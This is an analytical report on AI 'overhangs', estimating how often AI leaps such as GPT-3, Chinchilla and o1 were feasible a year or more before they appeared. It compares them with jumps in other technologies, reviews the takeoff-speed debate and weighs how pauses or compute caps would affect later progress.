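Arrow's argument explains why companies invest too little, but not why an opportunity can stay open after several people have noticed it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, addresses that in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He separates the question of whether a system is doing its job well from whether an individual could profit by doing it better, which people often confuse. For example, house prices in a town may be obviously too high, but someone who knows this can't easily profit from it because there is no practical way to bet against a particular house.

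Yudkowsky applies the idea to research with a simple model in which a project needs a researcher, who wants citations, and a funder, who wants prestige. A project that would help many people but bring neither citations nor prestige doesn't happen. If only the researchers have the wrong incentives, one altruistic researcher can take the project to a willing funder. If the funders have the wrong incentives too, an altruistic researcher can't get funding, and an altruistic funder can't find a qualified researcher. Each person is responding sensibly to the others, so the project can go undone for years.

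Image recognition before 2012 had a similar structure. Researchers whose methods couldn't exploit a huge collection of labelled photographs had little use for one, and neural networks performed poorly without one. Fei-Fei Li built ImageNet without waiting for demand, and Hinton's group could then act alone. The model also fits Google's market for computing, where a researcher who believed in a giant training run could not start it alone.

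Yudkowsky's explanation fits Chinchilla less well. A single team at any large laboratory could have run the decisive comparison for about $32,000 and would have gained from it, so the team didn't need anyone else's cooperation. Yudkowsky warns that anyone who relaxes their self-criticism can invent such an argument for almost anything, so we should use his explanation only where we can name the people whose cooperation was missing.

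### When waiting is the better plan

Some delays are sensible. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, showed, half in jest, that a long calculation can finish sooner if its owner goes to the beach first. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If a calculation would take N months on today's computer, and its owner waits s months before buying a new one, it finishes after:

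s + N × 2^(−s/18)

Waiting longer delays the start but shortens the calculation. A calculation that would take more than 26 months if started now will finish earliest if the owner waits until it would take 26 months, and then starts. For example, a 41-month job finishes about three months sooner if the owner waits a year. Anything that takes less than 26 months should start immediately.

The rule predicts the date of AlexNet surprisingly well. LeCun's 1989 workstation would have needed about 60,000 years to train it. Somebody with the same budget should, under the rule, have waited 22 years, until 2011, and finished in 2013. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in 2012. The agreement is partly luck, since graphics cards did not improve at exactly the rate the rule assumes.

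*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) extended the argument to AI, where methods improve as well as chips. If the two together improve at a continuous rate of g per year, the longest sensible run lasts 1/g years. Epoch AI has since estimated that methods improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, which makes the limit 8.6 months. Training AlexNet took less than a week and pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took 54 days, so neither team would have finished sooner by starting later.

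They could have saved money, though. Suppose that a training run costs $6 million today and will cost a third as much next year. Waiting saves $4 million, so starting now pays only if a year's lead is worth more than $4 million, or two thirds of today's cost. In general, if the cost falls by a factor of k in a year, the lead must be worth more than:

C × (1 − 1/k)

C is today's cost. With Epoch AI's combined rates for methods and hardware, k is about 4 and the lead must be worth $4.5 million. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that the core learning method has improved by only about 30% a year since the transformer. If the only savings came from those improvements and cheaper hardware, the lead would need to be worth $2.6 million.

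These thresholds are low for a company the size of Google, so waiting for lower costs can't explain why it didn't train a GPT-3. They are much higher for a university or a small company that can't sell what it makes.

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* compares the theory with the lengths of past training runs. The runs were within all but the strictest of the theory's limits, but the data did not support its account of how developers choose. One of the original authors replied that developers mostly weigh the benefit of further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. On this view, the value of a lead is still decisive, and only the developer can estimate it.

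### How "no money" comes to mean "no belief"

The waiting calculation assumes that the run will work. Suppose instead that a company thinks the $6 million project has a chance p of working, and expects a rival to try it this year. If the company waits and the rival succeeds, it can build its own version next year for $2 million. If the rival fails, the company spends nothing. Going first is then worthwhile only if a year's lead is worth more than:

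C/p − C/k

If p is 1, this gives the same $4 million as before. If p is 10%, it gives $58 million. The computers cost the same in both cases, but the sceptical company needs a prize more than fourteen times as large. Its managers might say that the project was too expensive, when the obstacle was their low estimate of p. The project also goes unbuilt if every company expects another to go first.

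Many Chinese companies seem to have reasoned like this. According to ChinaTalk's translation, they preferred to follow existing designs and focus on applications, because a new generation of models would arrive within months anyway. One researcher told the interviewers that managers would normally reject a proposal to redesign the attention mechanism, because most people lacked the confidence to try it. DeepSeek's compressed attention memory began as one young researcher's idea, and a team spent months making it work.

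DeepSeek's way of working made such ideas easier to try. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* (2026) cites leaked minutes of a meeting where Liang told investors that assigned tasks take up at most half of employees' working time. They can spend the rest on their own projects if computing power is available. Liang was trying to impress investors, so the real share of free time may be smaller. Still, a researcher at DeepSeek apparently needed much less agreement from colleagues than one at Google.

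Sponsors can also be hard to convince. Arrow observed that a buyer can't judge what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he has no reason to pay for it. People with a good idea for a model face the same difficulty, because the most convincing evidence is the finished model they are asking the sponsor to fund.

Researchers who can't find a sponsor usually wait until the experiment is cheap enough not to need one. In a comment on *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Gwern credits the roboticist Hans Moravec with predicting this in about 1998. Moravec assumed that nobody would lend AI researchers a supercomputer until their methods had succeeded, so progress would have to wait until a graduate student could buy the hardware for about $1,000. AlexNet's two graphics cards cost about that much. If computing power per euro grows 100- to 1,000-fold in a decade, as Cireşan's group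 estimated, a sceptical sponsor who offers $1,000 instead of $1 million delays a project by 10 to 15 years. AlexNet's actual delay was much shorter, because the labelled photographs didn't exist until 2010.

### Where rewards are large and visible

Other writers think long gaps are rare wherever people are really trying. Byrnes describes a school of thought, which he loosely associates with Paul Christiano, that says machine-learning researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow, except for entirely new approaches. He thinks the history of language models supports this view more than the alternative, that there are always thousands of person-years of improvements left to make, but he says the evidence isn't very strong.

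Chinchilla fits this view fairly well, since Gundlach and colleagues class its rule as a scale-dependent change, one that helped little until training runs became large. DeepSeek-V3 also fits, since it probably appeared within months of the last advance it depended on. Chess fits too, because programmers competed for decades and left too few easy improvements unused to allow a sudden leap.

The speed with which rivals followed a demonstrated reward is even better evidence. GPT-3 was feasible for about two years before OpenAI built it, but rivals needed only about a year to produce models of the same size. Reasoning models may have been feasible for 18 months before o1, and DeepSeek and Moonshot followed it within four months. The rivals had much the same money and staff before and after each demonstration. But their task was easier afterwards because they knew the goal was reachable, so the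 visibility of the reward can't fully explain their speed.

GPT-3 is the hardest case for the optimists. The potential reward was enormous, several companies could easily have afforded to build it, and GPT-2 had been a public hint since early 2019. A defender can reply that the reward wasn't visible yet, but the theory can't be wrong if a reward only counts as visible once somebody has collected it. A fairer test would judge visibility by what people wrote beforehand. By that standard, OpenAI and a few outsiders such as Gwern saw the reward, but the managers who controlled the largest budgets did not.

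The chatbots show that the reward must also go to the people who make the decision. Google's managers knew what LaMDA could do but expected the company to lose by releasing it. The unreleased models of 2026 are a different exception. Anthropic knows it could sell them at once but is holding them back because others might use them to do harm.

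## How often a leap was waiting to happen, and what forecasters should expect

Some AI advances that surprised people had already been possible for a year or more, while others depended on something new. This report counts the first kind in two ways. The strict count includes a leap only if all its inputs and ideas were public and affordable at least a year before it appeared. The loose count also includes a leap that was missing one idea, if people at the time could have found that idea. The classifications below, and the estimates based on them, are this report's own.

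### Ten leaps in AI

The list excludes chess, because programmers used up that overhang through small improvements, without a leap. It also excludes models that companies have not yet released.

| Leap | Strict | Loose | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | no | yes | dropout came out only months before the contest |
| GPT-2, 2019 | yes | yes | the transformer dates from 2017 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | yes | yes | several companies could have trained it from about 2018 |
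| Chinchilla, 2022 | yes | yes | Google had used far more text per parameter in 2019 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | arguable | yes | OpenAI's model was under a year old, but Google had a working chatbot 18 months earlier |
| o1, 2024 | arguable | arguable | GPT-4 may have been a strong enough starting point 18 months earlier |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | no | arguable | two of its refinements were less than a year old |
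| Mythos Preview, 2026 | no | no | Anthropic probably used several times more training compute |
| OpenAI's fall in pretraining loss, 2026 | no | arguable | it may have come from two years of delayed research, which was never public |
| Historical ciphers, 2026 | no | no | the solutions began as soon as a stronger model came out |

Three of the ten cases clearly pass the strict test and two more arguably do, so the rate is 30% to 50%. Five to eight pass the loose test, or 50% to 80%. Chinchilla is the weakest of the clear cases. Training on plenty of text was ordinary practice in 2019, but nobody had published a rule for how much was best. If that rule counts as a missing idea, the strict count falls by one.

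The strict cases all fall between 2019 and 2026, so there were three to five in eight years. If such leaps arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any year is about 30% to 45%. The leaps were modest. GPT-3 came about a year ahead of the trend in training compute, Chinchilla's correction was equivalent to about eleven months of growth in budgets, and o1 was equivalent to about nine months of progress on Epoch AI's capability index. A forecaster could reasonably expect such a leap, equivalent to about a year of ordinary progress, every two years or so.

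### Jumps in other technologies

Ten cases are too few to draw firm conclusions from, but other technologies have a longer history. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps in 38 trends, from the size of ships to the power of explosives.

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions from readers, acquaintances and online appeals, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. They looked for historical data on each suggestion and estimated how fast the trend had been rising before each new data point. They then expressed the size of a jump in years:

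jump = (gain ÷ earlier yearly rate) − years since the last data point

Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then gained 200 units in five years. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 100 years, so the jump is 95 years.

Ten events put at least one trend more than a century ahead and broke clearly with what came before. Another 53 caused smaller or less certain jumps. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one of the large, clear jumps, and on average these accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

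Some of the ten came from crossing a threshold. Aircraft improved for 16 years before anyone could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic nonstop. By then they were about four times as fast as the best ocean liners, so the speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped even though aircraft speeds had risen steadily. With enough range, the Wright brothers' 1903 plane, at 30 miles an hour, would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Nuclear weapons combined a newly discovered source of energy with a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

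Two or three of the ten leaps seem to have been possible for some time before they happened. Grace suggests that Germany could have built something like the Paris Gun some time before 1918, when the gun shelled Paris from 75 miles away. Such an inaccurate weapon was not worth building until the army wanted to frighten a whole city. The first working telegraph cable across the Atlantic lasted about a month and proved the idea, but the second came eight years later, mostly for lack of support. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, seems to have been built because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be good. A share of 20% to 30% is close to the bottom of the strict range for AI, though there is little evidence on each delay.

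The study can't test the AI estimate more directly, because it measures departures from a trend. A technology that stands still for a century and then catches up all at once would not count as a jump. The study also excludes jumps worth less than ten years of progress, so a one-year leap like GPT-3 would not have counted. AI Impacts (2015) found no jump of ten years or more from AlexNet or in chess programs.

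The researchers were also looking for jumps, so they treat their figures as a loose upper bound. A forum post, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, tries to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. After a review of each one, the post counts 12, or 24%, as having had a big jump, and guesses that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves 4, or 8%. A commenter from AI Impacts replied that they had already studied seven of the likely candidates and confirmed three, or about 43%, compared with the post's guess of a third.

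### Correcting for famous cases

The set of ten AI leaps has the same bias. People write about AlexNet and GPT-3 because those advances were surprising, and a leap that could have come years earlier makes a better story than one that came from using more chips.

The two studies of other technologies give a rough idea of how much such a bias can matter. AI Impacts' 32% equals odds of 0.47 to 1, whereas the Wikipedia list gives odds of 0.32 (for 24%) or 0.09 (for 8%). Searching for jumps therefore raised the odds of finding one by a factor, k, of somewhere between 1.5 and 5. If the choice of AI leaps was biased to a similar degree, and p is the share that passed a test, the corrected odds are:

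p / (k(1 − p))

| Test | Share counted | Corrected, k = 1.5 | Corrected, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30–50% | 22–40% | 8–17% |
| Loose | 50–80% | 40–73% | 17–44% |

This borrows a correction for jumps and applies it to overhangs, so it is no more than a guide.

The rates of independent discovery support the higher figures. The middle estimate from Potter's list of inventions was a 9% chance per year that somebody makes a given important invention once it is feasible. At that rate, 91% of inventions wait more than a year, and even at 21% a year, 79% do. AI researchers are evidently faster than that. But if only 8% of leaps had waited more than a year, researchers would have to be finding 92% of them within a year of their becoming possible. That is hard to believe, because the field took two years to correct its rule for dividing a training budget.

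With less weight on the lowest figures, a reasonable range for the strict test is 10% to 40%, and the best guess is about 25%. For the loose test, the range is 20% to 70%, and the best guess is about 50%.

### Level, date, winner and cost

An advance can surprise people by the level it reaches, the date it arrives, who makes it or how little it costs. Overhangs make the date especially hard to predict. If an advance depends on cheaper chips, forecasters can estimate its date by extrapolating chip prices. Once every input is available, the date depends on when somebody decides to try, which can't be predicted from price trends. A forecaster who thinks an ability is already feasible should therefore assign a substantial probability to it arriving next year, even if the trend points to a date three years away.

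More groups can also make a leap when it is already feasible. AlexNet needed only two gaming graphics cards, so a university group could beat any company. Costs surprise people when developers leave a known way to save money unused. DeepSeek-V3 looked so cheap next to a Llama model whose developers had done this.

An overhang can produce only a limited surprise in the level of capability, because it can't take a model beyond what existing inputs allow. Very large surprises in level probably need something new, such as the bigger training run that seems to explain most of Mythos Preview's jump. ChatGPT's level of capability was hardly a surprise, since developers had been able to buy similar models for almost a year, but people were startled by how fast it spread. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes a similar surprise over the World Wide Web, which spread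 quickly because many homes and offices already had computers with modems.

#### Smooth graphs and startled people

A model's abilities can surprise people even when its measured performance stays on trend. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts an argument about GPT-3 in which Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT models had mostly stayed on the existing trend in perplexity. Gwern replied that perplexity scores don't show in advance what a model will be able to do. He wrote that even OpenAI's researchers could not have said in 2015 that interesting behaviour would begin at around a billion parameters.

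For example, suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 0.6% of such tasks. At 99% it completes 37%, and at 99.9% it completes 90%. A plot of single-step accuracy would show a small, steady improvement even as the model went from useless to useful for the whole task.

A smooth trend may also depend on a series of separate inventions. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes how the capacity of optical cables rose through successive designs, each of which improved quickly and then levelled off. Moving from the third generation to the fourth required three changes at once, so progress stalled and then caught up. Gwern thinks AI progresses in much the same way, and that finding the next method in time to keep the trend going is informative.

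One commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* considers the question of continuity almost useless, because with enough hindsight nearly anything can be fitted to a smooth line. The commenter would rather ask whether a change was sudden for the people who had to react to it. European shipbuilding may have progressed gradually, for example, but the Aztecs experienced the change as sudden. This is a fair test for governments and companies, but the answer depends on how closely they were following the technology.

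### The dispute over AI takeoff

Leaps worth a year of progress are manageable. The question of whether far larger leaps are possible belongs to an older dispute about *takeoff*, the period in which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

Paul Christiano expects a fairly gradual takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He argues mainly that before anyone can build an extremely capable AI, somebody can build a slightly worse one and make money from it. Where the rewards are large, people quickly approach the best efficiency their data and hardware allow, so large unexploited gains should be rare. According to Astral Codex Ten, he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

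Eliezer Yudkowsky expects overlooked insights to have sudden, enormous effects. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he argues that a predecessor with 95% of the technology may have almost none of the impact. He gives the example of Bitcoin, since no earlier cryptocurrency had nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also compares an AI that improves itself to a nuclear chain reaction. A reaction that starts with a million neutrons has about 45 left after 10,000 generations if each neutron releases 0.999 others on average, but about 22 billion if each releases 1.001.

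Christiano replies that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it, so people will see research speed up first. Yudkowsky accepts that there may be a mediocre stage but thinks it could last only a month or an hour. They therefore disagree mainly about whether any warning will come early enough to matter.

Humans have similar brains to chimpanzees but vastly greater abilities, which Yudkowsky takes as evidence that a small change in design can have huge effects. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a lot of potential could go unused. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company with brilliant products that forgot to set up a sales department, and whose sales explode when it finally sets one up. AI companies are trying to make their models useful, so Christiano expects them to leave little potential unused in this way.

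AlphaGo is a harder case for Christiano because it far surpassed earlier Go programs. He explains the jump by arguing that few people had spent much on the problem before DeepMind did. He predicts that neglected things are easier to improve, and that such jumps will become rarer as AI spending grows.

AI Impacts has some evidence that large jumps are less common where people try harder to make progress. None of the six trends that tracked a product's main performance had a large jump, compared with 11 of the 16 that tracked a single feature, such as a ship's size. People presumably try harder to improve a product's main performance than a single feature. But six trends is a small sample, and Grace lists the effect of effort as an open question.

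The AI cases also mostly favour Christiano. Gaps were short when no idea was missing. The gains were worth about a year, and rivals soon caught up. GPT-3 and Chinchilla are partial exceptions, because rich companies missed gains they could easily have had.

#### A new kind of AI

Steven Byrnes shares Christiano's premise about efficiency but reaches a conclusion closer to Yudkowsky's. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he expects language models to be replaced by a different kind of AI that would not rely on training data for its abilities and would need very little computing power. If researchers soon approached that method's ceiling too, and the ceiling was far above human ability, the takeoff would be sudden.

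One objection is that if such a method existed, somebody would have found it. In *Foom and Doom 1*, Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs rarely arrive many years after they became possible. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo bat", a new shape of baseball bat that became known in 2025. Neither is a strong precedent for an industry that spends billions looking for improvements.

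Byrnes also predicts a "neuroscience overhang". He argues that once people understand in outline how the brain learns, they could quickly use the details in some 100,000 existing papers to solve any remaining problems. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of the post argues that early versions would be something like a thousand times less efficient, and that closing the gap would take a while.

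Almost all past leaps happened within deep learning, so forecasters have much less evidence about what a new method would do. For leaps within today's methods, they can reasonably use a year of progress as the typical size. AlexNet is the closest example of a change of paradigm, and its jump was the largest on the list, equal to three to six years of progress by a rough estimate.

### Whether a slowdown stores up a leap

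In 2026 several people, including Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development. A common objection is that chips would keep improving in the meantime, so companies could make up the lost progress as soon as the slowdown ended. In *Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts expects the result to fall between two simple possibilities: progress catches up with where it would have been, or it resumes at the old rate from where it stopped.

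*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searches several hundred graphs for a technology that caught up to its earlier trend after an outside event had paused it. The closest example was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress on the record in 1939, while engineers kept developing jet engines for aircraft. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years but did not quite return to the old trend.

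The post offers several reasons why catching up is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and investors and skilled workers move elsewhere in the meantime. A pause can also slow progress in the inputs to AI, since AI companies are among the main buyers of advanced chips. These reasons apply better to a long, uncertain ban than to a short pause with a known end date, during which companies would have good reason to keep their staff and go on buying chips. Few technologies have gone through a pause like that, so the lack of examples is only moderate evidence that catching up wouldn't follow one.

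*Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes the objection that a pause would do net harm from the weaker objection that it would help less than people expect. Even if progress caught up completely after a pause, that would support only the weaker objection, unless the sudden return to the trend did more damage than the delay prevented.

#### What a cap on research would store

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing AI progress while keeping the chips running. Companies would use at most 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable, and the rest for customers, safety research and other work. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent disaster, and want governments to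 use that time to set up something more durable.

In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research until a cap cuts that share to 15%. If the share returned to 64% when the cap ended, the research would have 4.3 times as much computing power overnight. Training compute ordinarily takes about a year to grow that much.

It would not store up the results of experiments that nobody had run. Research compute has an exponent of 0.45 in Ryan Greenblatt's formula, so with the same staff, the cap would reduce the pace of software progress to:

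(15/64)^0.45 ≈ 0.52

After a year, the company would have made about six months' progress in its methods and would still have to make the rest. On these assumptions, lifting the cap would produce a leap but recover only part of the lost year. The company might also earn more by serving more customers and spend the money on chips, which would make the leap larger.

Thompson argues that a slowdown would reduce overhangs, but he uses the word differently, to mean the gap between what released models can do and what people do with them. He thinks Claude Opus 4.5 became far more useful in late 2025 because Anthropic changed its *harness*, the software that runs the model and gives it tools, and not because of the model release itself. More time between models would let companies and customers make more such improvements. A pause could lead people to use more of the ability in old models while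 spare computing power builds up for new ones.

#### Limits on training compute

A government could limit the size of training runs instead, but better methods would gradually make the limit less effective. Suppose an ability that worries people takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, then in three years a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's could produce it. If it falls sixfold a year, a run that size could do so in less than two years. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which suggests that outsiders could easily set such a limit too high.

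Regulators could lower the limit every year, but they would have to guess how fast methods were improving. They could also add tests of what models can do, which would catch an efficient model whatever its size. A cap like Larsen and Dean's would slow the search for better methods, but it would do nothing about companies that don't take part.

A limit on the size of training runs could create an overhang, because researchers might discard scale-dependent methods they couldn't test in large runs. If the limit were later lifted, those methods could produce several improvements in quick succession.

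### Checks that forecasters can run

The most direct check is to test released models under better conditions than most users give them. A tester can record a model's score on the first attempt, then see how much the score rises with a better prompt, better tools and a hundred attempts. A large gap suggests an ability that further training could make reliable. GPT-3 users found an early hint of this kind four years before o1, when they discovered that having the model write out steps improved its arithmetic. Testers can also build their own harness instead of relying on a company's, as Thompson did with the help of AI agents, though he found it very difficult.

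It is also useful to record the cheapest model to reach each level of ability, listing training and running costs separately. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes accepts an estimate that the computation needed to run a model of a given quality falls about threefold a year, and attributes most of this to companies training small models on the output of larger ones. Such a fall shows how quickly others can copy an ability, but is little evidence of when the best models will improve. An unexpected fall in training cost is a stronger warning if the cheap model did not learn from a better one, because a richer company could use the same method in a much larger run.

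Forecasters should also pay attention to inventions that barely work. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a post from AI Impacts, finds that the first version of a new device is almost always terrible and that rapid improvement often follows. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message. The first nuclear weapon was an exception because the scientists, who had scarce materials and a war to win, solved many practical problems before testing anything. Forecasters could keep a list of poor but working demonstrations and ask once a year what would stop a well-funded team from improving each one.

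None of these checks shows what companies have built but not released. The four chatbots from before 2023 went 7 to 22 months without a public release, long enough to make many forecasts wrong. Companies sometimes disclose results before release. Anthropic, for example, described Mythos Preview's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws (quoted in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*), but it chose what to disclose and when.

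Regular disclosure would be more useful. Larsen and Dean want companies to log every computing job, classify it by purpose and publish the totals after an independent audit. If a company suddenly moved chips from serving customers to research, the totals could alert outsiders months before a release. Forecasters would also want to know when an internal model first passed a given test, and a company could publish the date and the score without explaining how it trained the model.
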